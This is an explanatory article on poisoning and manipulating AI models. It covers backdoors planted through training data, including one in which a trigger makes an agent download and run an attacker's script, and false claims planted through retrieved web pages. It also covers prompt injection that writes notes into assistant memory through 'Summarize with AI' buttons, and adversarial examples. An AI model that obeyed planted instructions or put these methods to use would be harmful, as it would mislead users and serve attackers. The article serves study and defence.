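A model that gives every token it writes a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Random text has a much higher perplexity, because each token is one of many thousands of improbable choices. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly worse.

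With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size tested. The approximate increases come from curves in Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
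| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 500, the curves for the four sizes nearly coincided. The backdoor appeared after a model had read roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text it had also read.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The researchers resumed its training from a half-finished version and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen.

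They found the same in *fine-tuning*, which continues training on a smaller set of examples. Here they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples made very little difference. If $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate roughly followed

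$$S \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,k}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so this one only summarizes their results within the range they tested.

### Why the number matters more than the rate

The theory of small groups explains much of this result. If nobody else uses a trigger phrase, the clean data contains no examples that counteract it, so 260 billion clean tokens do little more to prevent the backdoor than 12 billion. The model still needs some repetition to learn the pattern, as in the résumé experiments. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

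This reasoning applies to rare signals. A false claim about a famous person has to compete with every accurate page about that person, and the number of those pages grows with the web. The study gives no evidence that 250 pages could make a model place Paris in Italy.

The figure of 250 also isn't constant across models. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the size of the training steps. In the Pythia tests, packing more poisoned texts into each batch raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data before it learns the pattern.

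The researchers conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because the training data offer more places to insert a document while the attacker needs about the same number of documents. Anthropic, which helped to run the study, plays down the benefit to attackers. In its view, attackers were limited mainly by how hard it is to get any chosen text into a training set, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Both arguments seem sound. The study removed one reason to think large models were safe, but it didn't test whether 250 such documents would get past a filter. A filter would probably catch pages that end in hundreds of random tokens.

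### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers keep training a model after pretraining, so a backdoor has to survive that training to remain in the released model. In the Pythia tests, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. In one version, trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Five batches are a tiny part of the 143,000 in Pythia's training, but each holds 1,024 texts, so together they contained about 5,000 poisoned texts. During the clean training, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

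Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models of up to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests (90 out of 4,500) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, until clean preference training deactivated it.

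Less reassuringly, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the effects of poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the pretraining data survived post-training. Souly and colleagues describe that evidence as inconclusive, because backdoors that made a model output gibberish persisted but those that made it obey harmful requests mostly did not.

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each into an *agent*, a system that carries out computer tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script chosen by the attacker, who can rewrite the script later without changing the model.

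The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were imitation chats in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The researchers also compared two triggers, a string of characters that never occurs in normal text and file paths containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally.

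| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Success after all training, largest model, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | Statements of fact | 92.7% |
| Company name in a file path | Imitation chats | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Statements of fact | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Imitation chats | 0.0% |

These percentages count a test prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that did so in 1% of attempts would score about 28% on this measure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair for a widely used product, but the figures don't show how often the attack succeeds in a single encounter.

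Statements of fact may have lasted better because post-training changes a model's conversational style but not its beliefs about the world. This could also explain why preference training had almost no effect here (92.0% before, 91.3% after), although it deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*. In that paper, the clean examples and the backdoor both concerned the refusal of harmful requests. Nothing in the agent's training contradicted the false technical notes.

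The 250-document result does not hold for this attack. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 with the rare string, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the effect was barely measurable. The final agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, against 20% for a comparable model at the full rate. Each of these figures comes from a single model, and an intermediate rate gave a lower result than the 2,500 documents did, so the trend is uncertain.

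More worryingly, the attack worked better on larger models. All three sizes were trained on the same poisoned and clean data, yet success with the company name rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The largest models in the two studies had 4 and 13 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but have not tested this. They also don't know how well poisoning would work with the extra training stage that many developers now add after pretraining, which gives more weight to high-quality text.

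### How general damage grows with the poison rate

A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but enough bad text can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this general damage depends on the poison rate $\varepsilon$. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion weights on web text mixed with imitation chats, in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the assistant replied in gibberish or in French. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model trained in the same way:

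$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Smooth theories of training predict $a = 2$, and the restaurant example shows why. Suppose every honest customer gives four stars and a share $\varepsilon$ of all ratings are one-star fakes. The mean falls by $3\varepsilon$. If we measure damage as the average squared distance between the mean and the honest ratings, it is $9\varepsilon^2$. That is 0.0009 at a poison rate of 1% and 0.0036 at 2%, so doubling the poison rate quadruples the damage.

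The same happens in any model trained to the lowest point of a smooth loss. Poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, as in the approximation for adding one training example. The loss has no slope there, so for small shifts it rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that no fractional exponent is possible under these conditions.

In their experiments, however, the exponents were fractional and changed with model size and training length. The exponent started near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then fell during training in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones.

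Their explanation is that much of what a model can learn from text lies in rare examples. Training for a limited time teaches common patterns well and rare ones poorly. Let $\tau$ stand for how far the training gets into the rare patterns. Going further reduces the error from patterns not yet learned, which shrinks as $\tau^{-\beta}$. It also gives the poison more influence, because few honest examples oppose it there, and this error grows as $\varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma}$. The two errors are equal when

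$$\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

and each is then $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Since damage grows with the square of the error,

$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, the exponent is 1, and doubling the poison doubles the damage. If rare examples hardly matter, $\beta$ is very large and the exponent returns to 2.

Halder and colleagues could solve this exactly only for a simplified regression model. There, the exponent also depends on how much data the model has for each quantity it must learn. In one of their cases, it is 1 when data are plentiful and 1/2 when they are scarce. A developer who cut the poison in a dataset to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a ten-thousandth if the exponent were 2, but only to a tenth if it were 1/2. The link to language models is a hypothesis and assumes that training stops roughly when the two errors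 balance.

Halder and colleagues' law depends on the poison rate, while Souly and colleagues found that the rate hardly mattered. These results are compatible because the first study measured performance on clean text, which never contains the trigger, and the second measured what happens after the trigger. Clean text places almost no constraint on how a model continues an unknown phrase, so a few poisoned documents can change that continuation completely without affecting average performance. At the poison rate of the 13-billion-weight model, 0.00016%, the square of the rate is less than three in a trillion. General damage that small would be invisible even though the backdoor works. To see any general damage, Halder and colleagues had to use higher poison rates than backdoor studies do.

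### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison their own work because they object to companies training on it without permission. The best-known tool for this is *Nightshade* (2023), which artists run on their pictures before posting them. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the altered pictures look almost identical to the originals to people but are harder for AI systems to learn from.

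The attack changes what an image generator draws in response to a particular prompt without affecting its response to others. If illustrators treated their pictures of dragons, a generator trained on enough of them would draw dragons badly but still draw castles normally. As with a trigger phrase, few other training examples would counteract the treated ones, because the model learns what "dragon" means only from pictures with that word in the caption.

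*Nightshade* presents the attack as practical and expresses the hope that such tools will encourage developers and content owners to negotiate licences. The attack can deter scraping without ruining a commercial product, as long as it makes scraped pictures look riskier than licensed ones. A demonstration that the attack is feasible does not show whether altered pictures on artists' websites have damaged any commercial generator.

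Groups that write false text have the broader aim of feeding future models so much misleading material that people stop trusting the models, according to TechRadar. Supporters hope this will discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger models. In August, AdNews reported in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, founded in January, had 46,000 followers.

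The main success in that report was getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a planted claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search tool can do this by fetching the posts as it answers, so the incident isn't evidence that any model's weights changed. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective" at influencing how an AI system describes a situation, and compared them to companies' efforts to get their brands into AI answers. Neither article describes testing a trained model before and after a campaign.

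A rough calculation suggests that a group of this size could not carry out general sabotage. If all 46,000 followers wrote one post of 300 tokens and every post survived filtering, they would contribute about 14 million tokens, or 0.00014% of a training set of 10 trillion. By any of the exponents measured so far, the loss of general quality would be hard to detect. The same number of posts would be far more than enough for a simple backdoor if everyone used the same rare phrase in the same way. Posts that joke about many different subjects don't repeat a phrase like this, and the effect of a joke about a president is diluted by everything else written about him.

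Critics worry more about systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies than about ChatGPT. TechRadar argues that these systems often use narrower data and have fewer checks, so poison could do more harm there. Its example is a medical assistant that gives good advice except about one medical condition. A hospital's own records are unlikely to contain Reddit jokes, but many specialised systems are adapted from general models, and backdoors can survive that adaptation. The people harmed would be patients or customers who had no part in the dispute over scraping.

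This objection is stronger against some protests than others. An altered picture looks normal to anyone who visits the artist's website, so it mainly affects those who train on it and the people who use their models. A false news report can also mislead its readers. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because the group's posts are "clearly satire" and so not generally misleading under Reddit's rules. People can usually tell that the posts are jokes, but a crawler copies the text without the context that makes this clear.

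## Text and memories a model reads while answering

Many chatbots and search engines fetch web pages while they answer, so a joke on Reddit can reach their users long before any developer trains a model on it. Some assistants also keep notes about their users and reread those notes in later conversations, which gives an attacker a second way to influence the answers.

### How fetched text becomes an answer

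Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, looks for web content relevant to a query and passes it to a language model, which writes a brief answer from it. According to DuckDuckGo, each answer links to its one or two sources.

A language model calculates the probability of an answer $y$ from everything in its input. When the software adds fetched text $d$ to the question $x$, that probability becomes

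$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, d) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Changing the text $d$ that a model reads, for example by writing a web page, takes much less effort than changing the weights $\theta$ by poisoning training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, up to 2,000 poisoned ratings failed to make a small model state an invented fact in open-ended answers. If the invented fact is in the input, the model only has to repeat it.

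The attack can work as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, and it may take no more effort than writing a blog post. The operator can usually undo it easily by no longer fetching the page, whereas fixing a poisoned model requires retraining or replacing it.

### The hot-dog champion

As a test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota contest he had made up. He says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

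The effect is real, because the claim existed nowhere else and 24 hours is too short for a new round of training to have supplied it. But few people were likely to see the answer. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the subject is a flat line, so his page had almost no competition. A group that plants a rare signal in training data has the same advantage. The test is much weaker evidence about subjects that many reliable websites cover.

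The AI answer still named Germain as champion even after Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article about a later contest that she had won. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim had spread to more pages by then, including his BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. Deleting the original page would not have removed those copies.

Germain deliberately chose a silly subject, but he says he also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study published by a company. Someone who asks about a medical product is more likely to act on the answer and may not check it. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw Google's AI summaries were about half as likely to click on a search result.

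### A president's false death

The same thing can happen with a famous subject. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a case that AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) dates to 25 June. Search Assist also reported that Vice President JD Vance had died, and it cited ABC News and a website called WKNA49.

The story came from the Reddit group that plants false text for AI systems, but it reached the summary through WKNA49. RTVI's Russian-language report *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* describes WKNA49 as a fake local news outlet that publishes AI-generated articles and has used screenshots from the group. The second citation, an ABC News story, was genuine, but it was about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies and mentioned neither politician. It made the answer look better supported without confirming any of it. WKNA49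 could fool people too, and Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* called it "an official news channel".

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result. The incident record does not include how many people saw it. The false answer seems to have come from retrieval, because it linked to the pages it used and appeared less than three weeks after the supposed date of death. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, instead attributes the answer to poisoned training data.

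In a similar case that August, malicious edits to Wikipedia led Google to display a false report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had died. Google and Wikipedia both acted to correct it, according to the OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). A search company may keep its own copy of a page, so a false claim can remain on display after volunteers correct the original.

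These individual failures don't give a failure rate. In a broader test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked chatbots and AI search tools about foreign propaganda. The results were mostly reassuring, and NPR reported that the tools did "surprisingly well". Google displayed an AI summary for all but three of the queries, while Microsoft's Bing did so for fewer than half, so the reach of a false summary depends on the search engine.

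### Many searches, the same few pages

A deep-research agent splits a question into parts, runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that running many searches often doesn't dilute the influence of a single page, because the searches keep returning the same pages.

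Researchers from Cornell Tech put 176 questions to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel a Comcast subscription, with several versions of the question for each topic. Pages from sites where the public can post, mainly Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved one or more of these pages for several questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 questions that compared products.

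An attacker who comments on such a page doesn't need to know how anyone will word a question. Extra searches can help him. If each search independently had a 10% chance of returning his page, ten searches would have a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of returning it at least once. STORM, which retrieved the most pages per question, also retrieved the attacker's page most often.

Zhang and colleagues used a program that intercepted search results on their way to the agent, without posting anything on the real web. If the results included a page they had chosen in advance, the program added a sentence of about 13 words to that page's *snippet*, the short extract that a search engine shows with each link. Otherwise, it changed nothing. The added sentence recommended something invented. In one run, the agent then recommended a restaurant that does not exist in a report on Mexican food near Austin.

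The study separates three events. *Exposure* means that the agent receives the altered snippet, *citation* that the report cites the page, and *mention* that the report names the invented item. No report mentioned the item without exposure, so

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure})$$

These are the results when the researchers altered one page per topic.

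| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's headline figure of 38% to 51%, which its abstract calls a citation rate, comes from the last column. The fourth column is a better guide to an attacker's chances, because he can't be sure of exposure. It shows that the invented item appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports. Altering three pages per topic raised that to between 33% and 46%.

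Results varied by topic. After exposure, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model less readily accepted claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the attack failed at the first step because none of the searches returned the page the researchers had picked.

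Longer pages gave only limited protection. In another test, the systems received entire Reddit threads with about 130 words of promotion at the end. The added text made up 0.5% to 4% of what the systems retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the exposed reports mentioned the promoted item.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their pages. In response, the researchers simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements, using Co-STORM and a fictitious compound. In the simulation, the agent received the altered text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, 10% of the total.

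A real attacker would face obstacles that the main test left out. He can add a comment to a thread, but the search engine determines which words appear in the snippet, and moderators may delete the comment before it is indexed. The researchers also picked their target pages by watching the agents' own searches, and an outsider would have to approximate those with ordinary searches. But they put the promotion at the end of the threads, where it was least likely to work, and didn't use fake votes to move it up. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different with current models.

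Zhang and colleagues didn't test the attack on OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products because that would have required publishing false text on the web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they counted how many of the citations in the products' reports came from sites where the public can post. The share was 12.1% for Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's product. That suggests a large difference in exposure, but a system may read many pages that it doesn't cite.

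### What filtering achieved

The simplest defence in the study was to block eight of these sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops attackers from getting text into the report through them, but it also removes useful advice from people with first-hand experience. With the sites blocked, the average number of pages Co-STORM retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the quality of its reports, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

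That is a very small loss, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures everything the reports lost, since it mostly reflects how well the model writes up what it found. They tried blocking on only one of the three systems, and a list of eight sites leaves smaller forums and personal websites like Germain's unblocked.

They also tried to detect the planted text by its perplexity. This should work against random gibberish like that in the 250-document experiment, but a language model had written this promotion, and it was slightly more predictable than what people write on Reddit. A filter that discarded improbable text would have removed honest comments and kept the advertisement. Even with the rule reversed to flag the more predictable text, the best of three methods picked the poisoned snippet out of a pair only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

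Checking the finished report was no more reliable. A successful attack usually changed only a small part of the text, so the poisoned report was very similar to the clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic were.

A language model could also judge snippets before the agent uses them. The researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only sites where the public can post, and by 33% to 61% if it covered everything. They did not measure how many attacks it would catch.

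### Instructions behind a summary button

A stored memory can affect many answers, while fetched text normally affects only one. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can save a user's preferences, standing instructions and details of past projects. In later conversations, the software gives the model these notes along with the new question. Like fetched text, the notes change the model's input but not its weights, but the model treats them as the user's own wishes.

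Microsoft (2026) found companies planting notes in AI assistants' memories to promote themselves. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves a note that may tilt its answer towards that company when the user asks for buying advice weeks later. This is a form of prompt injection that the user triggers by clicking the button, without having read the prompt.

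Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and free tools had made the buttons easy to add.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The clearest evidence of an effect is a demonstration with a made-up website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots, in which an assistant has saved the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The trick can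 therefore alter an assistant's memory, but the screenshots don't show a biased answer afterwards. Microsoft, which sells security software, goes beyond this evidence when it warns readers that their assistant "may already be compromised".

Each click affects only one person's assistant, while a web page can influence the answers of everyone who asks about its subject. But if the company takes down the button or the whole website, the saved note remains until the user or the assistant's software deletes it. Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, though few people have a reason to look. Microsoft also warns, without giving an example, that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust the comments on it, which would benefit strangers as well as the company.

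### Where optimisation ends

Website owners have long tried to rank higher in search results. In *generative engine optimisation*, people write and arrange content so that AI systems are more likely to fetch and cite it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which authoritative wording, quotations and statistics affected whether a source appeared in an answer. A restaurant that replaces a photograph of its menu with plain text may be optimising for AI answers, and so is someone who praises an invented restaurant on Reddit. It is hard to write a rule that allows the first and forbids the second.

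Google defines spam by its purpose. Its policy previously described spam as web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". The current definition also covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google's search engine. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May, about three weeks before the supposed date of Trump's death, and notes that Google called it a clarification and introduced no new rules. The policy bans practices including hidden text, automatically generated links and masses of unoriginal pages, but allows forums, affiliate links and properly marked paid links.

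A rule about purpose covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but all optimisation is meant to influence the result, so Google has to decide which motives are acceptable. Google can enforce the rule by ranking a site lower or removing it from the results, but neither penalty affects a prompt emailed to another company's assistant.

Google also tells website owners that these tricks are mostly pointless. Its guide to AI search calls generative engine optimisation "still SEO" (ordinary search engine optimisation). Search Engine Journal's *Google’s New AI Search Guide Calls AEO And GEO ‘Still SEO’* lists techniques that Google considers unnecessary, such as rewriting pages specially for AI. Previsible's *Google Just Published Its First Official Guide to AI Search Optimization* quotes Google's view that seeking fake mentions of a brand "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its systems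 favour quality and filter out spam. The Cornell Tech results suggest that a single fake mention can help a great deal if it gets past the filters, but the simulation inserted the text after the search, so it did not test them.

Truth would be a simpler boundary, but it would be hard to apply to advertising, much of which is opinion. False claims do the most obvious harm, and anyone can establish that a restaurant doesn't exist. But Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and about 44% of the time it cited a company's own ranking that put the company first. Such a ranking would be hard to prove false. A truth test would also allow a hidden instruction telling a model to remember accurate facts about a product.

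Microsoft objects to the summary buttons for their lack of openness, comparing them to adware, which displays advertising without the user's informed consent. By this standard, a company may praise itself on its own website, where readers can see who is speaking, but it may not hide an instruction behind a button or pose as a satisfied customer. Openness is easier to check than motive, since an investigator can often find out who wrote a text and whether human visitors can see it. But a rule requiring only openness would allow lies told openly, such as the false ranking Germain published under his own name, so a workable rule has to forbid both concealment and false statements of fact.

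Openness matters in political campaigns even when nobody can settle whether the content is true. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website in the name of a fake American think tank, which published more than half a million words in nine days to try to make chatbots argue for Israel. An advertising firm had created it and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. The column objects to calling this "generative engine optimization" because the term plays down the damage. The website fails the openness test because readers could not tell who had paid for it. The column reports the website's output and cost but does not compare what chatbots said before and after, so it does not establish whether the website did any damage.

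## Weaknesses inside the model itself

The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons only had to supply text that a model might follow; they didn't have to break into anyone's assistant. An operator could secure every server, account and line of code around that model without changing how it responds to the text.

A model can have weaknesses because nobody specified its behaviour in full. Training fits the weights to a set of examples, but the weights also determine the model's output for every other input. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that researchers use to compare classifiers, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. A trained classifier gives an answer for all of them, but its developers have checked its answers only for the 60,000 in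 the collection.

Reading a neural network's weights doesn't assure an engineer that the network will follow a given rule on every input. Ordinary programs accept just as many inputs, but an engineer can read a line of code that rejects passwords longer than 64 characters and know that it applies to every password.

A common software flaw makes a useful comparison. In database injection, a website executes part of a visitor's text as a database command.

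| | Software flaw | Learned weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A particular piece of code or a setting | Usually spread over many weights, none of them wrong on its own |
| Cause | A programmer's mistake or omission | Training that rewarded a good fit to the examples and nothing else |
| Test | Reproduce the failure, then check that the new code blocks every input of that kind | Measure how often known attacks succeed, which says little about attacks nobody has tried |
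| Repair | Correct the code and install the update | Retrain the model, filter its inputs or limit what it can do, often at some cost in performance |
| Disclosure | Tell the vendor privately and publish after the update | Possibly warn many developers at once, with no update to wait for |

The last row follows from the fact that the same altered input can fool different models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) cites experiments in which this happened to classifiers with different designs and different training data. A researcher who finds such an input may therefore have found a weakness in products from several companies, and none of those companies can remove it by a set date.

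### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples are the best-studied weakness of this kind. Suppose a simple linear model classifies grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each of the 10,000 pixels, between 0 and 1, by that pixel's weight, which is either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive score means "cat".

An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If he darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, all the effects point the same way. With $n$ pixels, weights of size $m$ and changes of size $\varepsilon$, the score falls by

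$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 1$$

If he picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only

$$\varepsilon\, m\, \sqrt{n} = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.01$$

If the model converts its score into a probability with the function $\sigma$ from preference training, a score of 0.5 means a 62% probability of a cat. The random change leaves this at 62%, but the aligned change reduces it to 38%, and the model's answer becomes "not a cat". The aligned change affects the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as the random one, so the difference grows with the number of pixels.

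Tests with noisy pictures can give false reassurance. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the images they used to train networks to read handwritten digits. Those networks still misread 86% to 90% of digits that the researchers had altered to cause errors, about the same share as a network trained without noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small changes in their input because they are nearly linear, since engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They calculated how the loss changes with each pixel, instead of with each weight as in training, and moved every pixel one small step in the direction that raised the loss. This caused a network to misread 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. In a demonstration with a photograph,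 each pixel changed by at most about the smallest brightness step that the file could store.

The calculation requires the model's weights, which outsiders seldom have. They can instead alter an input to fool a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. When Goodfellow and colleagues used one network to create altered images of digits, a second network misclassified 40.9% of them.

### Linearity, fragile features and geometry

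Researchers still disagree about why such inputs exist. The linear explanation predicts that a single, easily computed step will find them. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports this explanation by proving that this sort of step works on fully connected networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so the weakness can't come entirely from the training data.

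*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region. The researchers found them in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out the literal version but not a looser one, since a network's response can bend slightly at many boundaries and still be nearly linear.

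A second explanation is that the altered pixels carry real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input $x$. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

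$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The shape of an ear is a useful and robust feature, while a faint texture that people can't see may be just as useful but easy to reverse. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them because both improve accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until a standard classifier put it in a different, randomly chosen class. They then gave the picture that class as its label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures identified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all the pictures from one class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier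 trained on those pictures still identified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

It could only have learned this from the faint alterations, so at least some of them must contain patterns that also help with ordinary pictures. This would also explain why one altered picture fools several models, since models trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

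The third explanation is geometric. Suppose a classifier reports whether black or white is the majority colour in random pictures of 10,000 black or white pixels. The number of white pixels is usually within about 50 of 5,000, so changing about 40 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture, is enough on average to reverse the answer. In a 100-pixel picture, it takes about 4%. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that extend it to other classifiers, showing that as inputs gain dimensions, most points lie relatively close to a boundary between classes.

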